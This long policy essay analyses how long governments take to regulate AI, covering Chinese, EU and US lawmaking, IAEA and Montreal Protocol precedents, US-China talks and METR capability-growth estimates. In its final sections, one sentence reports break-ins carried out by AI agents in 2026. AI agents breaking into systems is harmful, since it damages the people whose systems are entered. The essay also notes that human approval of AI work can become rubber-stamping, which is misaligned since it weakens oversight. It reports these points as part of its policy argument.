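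China was the fastest on every milestone for which it had a binding rule. It had one 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5.0 months after GPT-4. For self-driving cars it took 9.5 months, compared with two years in the United States. The EU's median total lag was between 32.1 and 62.2 months. By the end of 2025, no jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at biological AI such as AlphaFold 2.

The analysis gives no median wait for Britain or the United States because most milestones in both countries still lacked a binding rule when the count ended. A median can be computed only once at least half the waits are over. Governments usually recognised new capabilities fairly quickly, and most of the delay came between recognition and binding law.

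For China, the analysis gives a median lag of 10.2 months if each milestone is counted separately and 31 months if related milestones are merged. The two figures differ because one rule can cover several milestones. China's generative AI rules of August 2023, for example, came five months after GPT-4, eight and a half months after ChatGPT and about 38 months after GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The median lag is eight and a half months if these releases count as three milestones, but the lag is about 38 months if they count as one capability that first appeared with GPT-3.

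The merged count is probably the better guide to how long a new kind of AI goes unregulated, because a government doesn't start again with each new model. It also narrows China's lead. The EU's median in the merged count is at least 62 months, about twice China's, while in the separate count the EU is three to six times slower.

These numbers are rough. One person chose the milestones and coded the dates by hand. With only six milestones, a different judgement about one of them could move a median by many months. At least one date looks wrong. The analysis puts China's draft rules on generative AI about 170 days after ChatGPT's release, but the CAC published them on 11 April 2023, 132 days after the release.

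T1 is especially open to argument. The analysis, like the first table in this section, dates the EU's recognition of ChatGPT to its 2021 proposal, 19 months before ChatGPT existed. But that proposal left out general-purpose AI, so it hardly recognised chatbots. If recognition came in December 2022, when the Council's position included general-purpose AI, the EU's recognition lag was about a week and its agreement lag only 17 months. The total lag would be the same.

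Another index, Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, measures from when somebody documents a failure. It counts more than eight years between evidence of racial bias in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, and a regulator with the power to act. Its fastest case took 65 days. In that case, a Waymo driverless car had a near miss with a school bus, and the US road safety regulator, which already had authority over cars, obtained a recall. This index and the milestone study measure different things, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

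### Why was China faster?

China has fewer veto players than the EU, and this surely helped the CAC. No opposition party could block its rules, and no court was likely to strike them down. But under the same political system, China has not produced a general AI law in three and a half years, roughly as long as Congress has been discussing an AI regulator. Having few veto players therefore can't by itself explain why one Chinese measure took months and another is taking years.

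Britain is even harder to explain this way. Its government, with a majority of more than 150 seats, could have passed an AI bill at almost any time since July 2024. Ministers apparently didn't want the bill enough to risk annoying Washington or the industry, and a count of vetoes doesn't measure their willingness to take that risk.

Existing agencies probably made more difference. The CAC already had staff, legal powers and a registry when ChatGPT was released. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT even sooner, about four months after its release, under a 2016 privacy law. Failure First's 65-day case also involved a regulator that already had the authority it needed.

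Narrow rules are also quicker to make, because each one affects fewer interests. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes China's approach as "small steps", with each set of rules fitted to the risks of one application. Britain's law on self-driving cars fits the same pattern. But narrow rules usually go to an agency that already knows the field, so it's hard to tell how much of the speed comes from the narrow scope and how much from the existing agency. A narrow law that created a new regulator would help separate the two effects, but none of these governments has passed one for AI.

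How long a law takes may also depend on how much it demands. Japan and South Korea both passed broad laws through divided legislatures with little resistance, and both laws require little of companies. CSIS found a similar pattern among US states, where the most demanding bills on frontier models failed and modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. If this explanation is right, a government can pass a general AI law fairly quickly as long as it accepts a weak one. China's quick rules also fit, at least on penalties, since fines under the recommendation rules are capped at 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. The EU spent years agreeing on a law whose fines could run into billions.

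### What speed costs

People had about a month to comment on China's draft generative AI rules, from 11 April to 10 May 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The draft required training data and chatbot output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. It also told companies to retrain a model within three months of learning that it produced banned content. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China softened the text in several places, probably because of feedback from companies. A month may be enough for companies with lawyers and contacts in the ministries, but users and small organisations need longer to notice a draft and respond.

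The harm to rights is more serious. Information control was a central aim of all three sets of Chinese rules. The deep synthesis rules require content to follow the "correct political direction" and make users register under their real names. The recommendation rules also contain protections that many Europeans would welcome, including a right to switch off personalised feeds and limits on how algorithms schedule delivery workers. But people who objected to the censorship had no independent legislature or court that could remove it. The harm comes more from China's political system than from the speed of its rulemaking, though the lack of such checks also helped make that speed possible.

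Rules written quickly can also go out of date quickly. The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and within five months it had drafted new ones covering almost the same systems. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app. Sheehan writes that Chinese regulators accept this confusion in order to keep up with the technology. The EU's slower process hasn't given companies much more certainty. Those that prepared early for the high-risk duties due to take effect in August 2026 learned about three months beforehand that the date would be postponed by sixteen months.

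In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to make the AI Act easier to update by letting the Commission add whole new areas to the list of high-risk uses without another law. A Verfassungsblog article supported the idea but acknowledged that it would reduce democratic legitimacy, because the Commission could change the law without active approval from the Parliament and the Council. Either of them could still have blocked a change or taken the power back, which seems a reasonable safeguard. The article is less convincing when it answers the worry that shifting rules would deter investment. It points to the billions the EU spends on AI research, but subsidies don't make next year's rules more predictable for companies. The final Act lets the Commission add uses only within areas already on the list, so adding a new area still requires the consent of both the Parliament and the Council.

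## Why do international AI institutions take longer still?

AI has no international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. The United States took far less time to create its own nuclear agency. After opening, the IAEA took another forty years to gain most of its present inspection powers.

### Consent, ratification and verification

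A treaty binds only the countries that consent to it, whereas a national law also binds people who voted against it. A country that refuses to join a treaty can still benefit from everyone else's restraint. A treaty on frontier models would achieve little without both the United States and China, so in practice either could veto it.

Negotiators then have to get the treaty through their own political systems. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one, compared with 41 for an ordinary bill. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The Senate rejected it in 1999, several other countries on the list haven't ratified it, and after thirty years it is still not in force. A president can avoid the Senate by making a less formal deal, but the next president can drop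 it just as easily.

Rivals also have to check that the other side is complying. A national regulator can demand documents and go to court, but foreign inspectors need the consent of the government they are inspecting, and their visits may expose military or commercial secrets. Satellites can spot a large AI data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

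### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. On 31 December the commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That majority would have been enough to pass a law in a parliament, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Perhaps no plan could have succeeded, because the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

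President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953. He proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from the governments that had it and distribute it for uses such as electricity and medicine. No country would have to disarm, and those without nuclear technology would get help acquiring it. The negotiations were still difficult. The Soviet Union at first wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons, and India objected to inspections that would apply to countries receiving help but not to countries with nuclear weapons.

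A conference of 81 countries approved the agency's statute in October 1956. It took effect on 29 July 1957, nearly 44 months after the speech. This stage was fairly quick because only 18 countries had to ratify the statute, including three from a group of five leading nuclear countries, so no single country could hold it up.

The new agency could inspect only what countries had received through it or had agreed to let it inspect. Its powers grew slowly:

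- In 1961 it adopted its first general inspection rules, which covered only small reactors.
- In 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their nuclear material.
- In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had been passing routine inspections at the sites it declared.
- In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples.

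Countries can still refuse the Additional Protocol. The United States signed its own version in 1998, but the Senate didn't consent until 2004. Congress then had to pass a law to implement the protocol, which took effect only in 2009.

The IAEA has little power to punish anyone. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The board reported North Korea in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

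### The Montreal Protocol

Governments took about nine months to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The signing came 13 years after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their 1974 warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators.

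Agreement was easier than in the nuclear case mainly because the United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites an official American estimate that the country would gain more than $1.3 trillion in benefits by cutting CFCs unilaterally, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes looked feasible. The largest producer, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986. American producers feared strict rules at home that their foreign competitors would escape. Negotiators also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

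The protocol partly avoids repeated ratification. Its members can speed up cuts to chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, though adding a new chemical requires an amendment. Cheating is also hard to hide for long because CFCs collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

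Like CFCs, frontier models are made by a small number of companies. But AI is closer to nuclear weapons in two other ways. A country that gives up a powerful AI system has no substitute for it, especially in its armed forces, and air monitoring would not reveal a secret training run.

### What exists for AI

No international body set up for AI so far can make or enforce rules for companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but the treaty exempts national security and creates no inspectors.

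A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The declarations that governments sign at these summits aren't legally binding. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but no summit can penalise a company that doesn't. The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues wrote it with advice from representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The list names China but not the United States.

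The network of national testing institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests. The network has no legal powers, so its members can examine a model only if national law or the developer allows it.

UN members called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in September 2024, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025 by a resolution that required no ratification. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, so even a body with no power over anyone took about eighteen months to start work. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first findings, published in July, were meant to give governments shared evidence. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries,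 argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy. These goals may conflict, because giving governments influence over the panel may make them trust it more but scientists trust it less.

The first dialogue brought governments, companies, academics and campaigners to Geneva for two days in July, as described in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The dialogue can't adopt binding rules. By November, new co-chairs were planning a second meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

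### The United States and China

In 2026, the United States and China agreed to resume official AI safety talks, which had been suspended for two years. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", though China's own statement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still used the term artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

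An incident channel can start much sooner than a treaty. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, without Senate ratification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. That seems right, but a channel doesn't oblige either government to send a warning or act on one. In mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

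Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no new institution or rule.

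On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As long as that remains American policy, the dialogue is unlikely to become a regulator. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

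### National rules first, or a treaty first?

Some opponents of strict AI laws argue that the United States can't restrict its own companies while China is free to continue. If they are right, domestic action has to wait for an international deal. Others think national regulators must come first, because a government can't credibly promise other countries something it has no power to enforce at home.

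The earlier cases support starting with national regulation. The United States had its nuclear agency ten years before the IAEA opened, and it banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. The IAEA also relies on national authorities, which keep accounts of nuclear material for its inspectors to check. An AI treaty would probably need similar national bodies to track what each large data centre is doing. But these cases don't prove that domestic rules caused the treaties.

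A simple example shows what the two sides disagree about. Two countries each choose whether to regulate AI or race. If both regulate, each gets 3, but a country that regulates alone gets 0. A country that races gets 4 − c if the other regulates and 2 − c if the other also races, where c is the harm it expects its own racing to do to itself, for instance through an accident in one of its laboratories.

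| Harm from its own racing | Best choice if the other regulates | Best choice if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1 | Race | Race |
| c between 1 and 2 | Regulate | Race |
| c above 2 | Regulate | Regulate |

In the first row, each country would break a deal if it could do so unnoticed, so only a treaty with reliable inspections and penalties would help. In the second, each will regulate if it is confident the other is too, so verification is enough. In the last row, a country should regulate without waiting for anyone, as the United States could have done with CFCs. People who expect frontier AI to be dangerous mainly in a rival's hands will give c a low value, and people who worry about losing control of their own systems will give it a high one.

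The EU, South Korea and China made binding AI rules without waiting for a treaty, so rivalry doesn't prevent all domestic regulation. But none of those rules requires developers to slow down, so they are weak evidence about whether a country would accept a slowdown if others didn't. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) says that Silicon Valley often blames China for the race, although the fiercest pressure since ChatGPT seems to have come from competition among American companies. A national law could reduce that pressure without Chinese consent.

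### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants national rules now but would make a pause depend on China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei distinguishes this "pacing" from a halt and considers the evaluators key to verifying any promise.

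On 6 December 2026 Amodei opposed a pause in AI development by the United States alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try". Newsweek reports that the pause would have to be verifiable and "truly global". Meanwhile, Amodei wants democracies to regulate their own companies and slow China down with chip export controls, better laboratory security and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In this example, these measures would reduce what a country loses by regulating alone.

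Critics have challenged this plan from different directions:

- Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest.
- The Toda Peace Institute, replying to earlier writing by Amodei, argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on this scale. It wants a UN process on verification and a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

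Bauschard's objection is good, because the case for waiting for China depends on how bad falling behind would be. The Toda proposal is closer to Baruch's plan than to Eisenhower's, and it would require both the United States and China to accept outside authority over their best models. Starting with verification alone seems more realistic.

Amodei thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, but negotiating one could take years. If a treaty took as long as the IAEA did to set up after Eisenhower's speech, a pause proposed in December 2026 would begin in August 2030. An informal deal between two presidents could come much sooner, but would still need a way to check compliance.

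Amodei's measures against China could also make a deal less likely. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions may give American regulators more room to slow their own companies, but they give Beijing a reason to distrust any inspection Washington proposes.

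## How much does AI change while a law is being made?

The software tasks that leading AI models can complete become between 11 and 64 times longer in two years, and two years would be quick for creating an AI regulator. The range comes from a simple formula. If a measure of capability doubles every d months and a law takes T months to make, the measure grows in that time by a factor of

2^(T/d).

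With a doubling time of seven months, 2^(24/7) is about 11. With a doubling time of four months, 2^(24/4) is 64.

| Period | Months | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT to China's generative AI rules | 8½ | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |
| A law that takes two years | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to final approval | 37 | 39 times | 610 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to power to fine makers of general-purpose models | 63 | 512 times | 55,000 times |

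Because the growth is exponential, small reductions in time matter a lot. If the EU had taken 42 months instead of 63, a third less time, growth at the slower rate would have been by a factor of 64 instead of 512. Rounding matters too, since counting April 2021 to August 2026 as 64 months raises the 512 to about 565.

### Where the doubling times come from

Both doubling times come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time it takes people. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon isn't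 how long a model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

According to METR (2026), the original data, published in March 2025, showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A revision in January 2026 put the doubling time at 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023.

We can check both rates against AI progress after the EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021. METR originally measured a time horizon of about nine seconds for GPT-3, one of the best models at that time. Over the next 58 months, a seven-month doubling time would have raised this to 47 minutes and a four-month doubling time to 58 hours. The measured value for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the uncertainty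 is large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even 5.3 hours is far more than 47 minutes, so the seven-month doubling time underestimates progress over this period.

By mid-2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical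 arguments.

If the growth continues at the slower rate, a time horizon of 16 hours would become 172 hours after two years, or about a month of full-time work. At the faster rate, it would become 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A legislator who begins drafting now would need rules that work in either case.

### What the time horizon doesn't measure

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the result. In most jobs, however, people rely on what they know about a project, deal with colleagues and produce work whose quality is a matter of opinion. METR compares a model with a two-hour time horizon to a new employee or freelancer given two hours. It also finds that models do worse on messier tasks. Other fields show similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks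 AI progress, found that progress has recently accelerated mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models.

The long tasks are also the least certain part of the measure. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more allowance for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

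That is reassuring for this calculation, which uses only the doubling time, so an error that made every time horizon twice as long as it should be would cancel out. But even a 10 per cent error in the doubling time matters over a long period. Over 63 months, time horizons grow by a factor of 290 if they double every 7.7 months, and by a factor of 1,024 if they double every 6.3 months.

The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth during the EU's 63 months came from this easier range, so "512 times" overstates how much the models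 improved.

How badly a law will fit AI by the time it takes effect depends on whether advances in AI have invalidated an assumption its drafters made, which none of these multiples measures. Suppose a bill requires a person to approve each piece of work an AI agent completes. This is practical when each piece would have taken a person ten minutes. If each would have taken a month, the reviewer may need days to check it properly, and many reviewers will probably just click "approve". A ban on using AI to impersonate an election candidate would fit equally well in either case.

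### The EU's law changed during drafting

The EU's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their purpose. It listed areas such as law enforcement, and uses within each area, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend. Providers of listed systems had to manage risks, meet data standards and assess their own compliance before sale. Providers of most other systems had few duties or none. This approach works for software that a court buys to assess defendants, but a general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applicants or help with a cyberattack, and its developer doesn't know how customers will use it.

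Negotiators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. All developers of these models must document them, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The EU might have done worse by moving faster. If it had finished in 18 months, it would have adopted the law in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and probably without that chapter. It would then have needed to amend the new law almost immediately.

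The threshold started to become less useful soon after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this inference-time scaling and report especially large gains from it in mathematics, software engineering and science. The EU's threshold counts the computing power a developer uses before release, including for fine-tuning, but not the computing power the model uses to answer questions.

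Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and then lets it use a hundred times more computing power on each answer. The model may now solve problems that a larger model answering immediately can't, but the law still presumes that only the larger one is a systemic risk.

This weakens the threshold but doesn't make it useless. Bengio and colleagues find that more computing power in training also continues to improve models, so the most capable ones will usually be above 10²⁵. The drafters also gave the Commission power to change the threshold, and to designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of what it can do. But designation requires officials to notice the model and defend their decision, which is harder for a small office than counting operations. The FRONTIER Act's training threshold has the same weakness.

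### Do slow organisations give governments more time?

A law that lags behind AI's capabilities can still arrive before most of their effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. If this is right, institutions have more time than one would expect from METR's numbers.

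Two of the three had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity is the best historical support for their view. Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened. They took about another twenty years to supply half. At first, many factory owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

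Even if this argument is entirely correct, a constant delay between new capabilities and their effects gives governments only a fixed amount of extra time. Suppose every new capability takes three years to have an effect, and a law takes five years to make. The law is then two years late instead of five, but the effects still double as often as the capabilities do. Governments get lasting relief only if adoption keeps falling further behind capabilities.

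People have adopted AI quickly. According to Verfassungsblog, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram took two and a half years, and ChatGPT took two months. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Adoption is uneven, though. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

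These numbers don't refute Kapoor and colleagues, because people can ask a chatbot for recipes without their companies reorganising. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Robots should spread even more slowly because, as Liu points out, companies have to buy them, certify their safety and redesign the workplace around them.

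But Liu adds that once robots are in place, a software update could spread a new ability faster than institutions can adjust. The same is already true of chatbots. They took time to gain users, but a better model can now reach hundreds of millions of existing users within days. By contrast, a factory owner who wanted a better electric motor had to buy and install one.

### AI inside AI companies

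AI companies are a harder test of the slow-adoption argument, because few organisations have more reason to use AI or know more about it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. OpenAI has clearly adopted AI quickly, but its agents still fail at a lot of ordinary work.

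Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with benchmarks and finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam thinks the gap is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real use would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks if capability doubles every four months, or 35 months behind if it doubles every seven. Either delay would give a legislature useful time, though less than the EU needed.

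The estimate is rough. It depends on converting one benchmark into another. Naam also acknowledges that some tasks people gave the agents may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. In addition, Naam has little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

Evidence about Anthropic suggests much faster change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The summary also reports METR's conclusion that AI doing AI research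 probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Kapoor and colleagues are much more doubtful. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and when they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR's own finding about useless AI-designed evaluations supports their doubts. Still, AI can speed up research a great deal by doing the coding while people choose the questions, so neither result rules out a doubling of research speed.

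If research sped up, the original formula would underestimate how much AI changes while a law is being made. Suppose a law takes two years to make, and a measure of capability doubles every four months in the first year and every two months in the second. The measure would double three times in the first year and six times in the second, growing 512-fold. If it kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold.

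How much time a regulator has depends on what it will regulate. Hospitals, schools and employers will change slowly, so a body that supervises their use of AI can probably count on some delay. But a hacker can use a new model without reorganising anything, and the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in the summer of 2026 didn't depend on anyone else adopting AI. For dangers like these, a government should assume that the effects can begin as soon as the capability exists, possibly before the public knows about it.

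### When would work on a regulator have to start?

If a government knows when it will need a regulator, it can calculate the latest date to start creating one. This is the date it needs the regulator minus the expected time from the start of serious work to enforcement.

Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Patel's podcast later that month. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

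The table uses a short lag of two years, roughly what a country might manage with a bill already drafted and existing staff to take over. The long lag is 63 months, the time the EU took to go from proposal to enforcement powers. The table treats each forecast year as starting on 1 January.

| Forecast | Regulator needed by | Latest start, two-year lag | Latest start, 63-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
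| Erdil, 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion | January 2029 | January 2027 | October 2023 |
| Patel, AI matches the best experts | January 2030 | January 2028 | October 2024 |
| Erdil, median for full automation | January 2040 | January 2038 | October 2034 |

If Patel's forecast is right, quick lawmakers have about a year before they need to start, but a government as slow as the EU should have started more than two years ago. A regulator that opens on Erdil's median date has an even chance of being too late, so that date is a poor deadline even though it seems to leave plenty of time. A government that accepts Erdil's forecasts but doesn't want to run a 20 per cent risk of being too late for an intelligence explosion has to use the first row, where even quick lawmakers need to start next month. So people with very different median forecasts may agree on when to start.

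The two forecasters are also predicting different things. Patel is predicting what AI will be able to do, while full automation also requires companies to use AI throughout the economy. Part of the ten-year difference may therefore reflect slow adoption. A regulator that tests frontier models would need to be ready by the time AI has these abilities, and one that deals with mass unemployment by the time companies have widely adopted it. Both would need time beforehand to learn the job.

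Forecasts can also change faster than governments can react. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to be at least the better part of a decade away. If that means early 2034, a government facing a 63-month lag would have had to start by October 2028. Patel's new forecast moved that deadline to October 2024, so a government that was waiting to start would have gone from having nearly two years left to being two years late. Cotra had a similar surprise on a smaller scale. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March the measured value was already half that.

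If sponsors reintroduce one of the current US bills in January 2027 and the whole process takes two years, the regulator will begin enforcing rules in January 2029, a year before Patel's date. If Congress and the new agency take as long as the EU did, enforcement will begin in April 2032.

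## Is it better to regulate early or to wait?

Waiting makes sense if a government can act soon after it discovers a harm and people can still undo most of the damage. Few governments could create an AI regulator that quickly, and some damage from AI would be permanent. But these problems don't justify strict rules now, because legislators often design early rules badly. Creating the regulator early and leaving most of the strict rules until later would resolve much of the disagreement.

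### The case for waiting

A company that isn't sure people will want its product can buy land for a factory now and decide later whether to build. Finance theorists call this right to invest later, without any duty to do so, a real option. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the idea to AI laws. A legislature that waits can still regulate next year, when it knows more. The option value of waiting is the benefit of putting off a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until then. Passing a law now gives up that value, so a law can be worth passing eventually but not yet.

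Rinehart also thinks the pacing problem looks worse than it is, because existing law already covers much of what AI companies do. Another worry is that states will pass bad laws in their hurry to give companies legal certainty.

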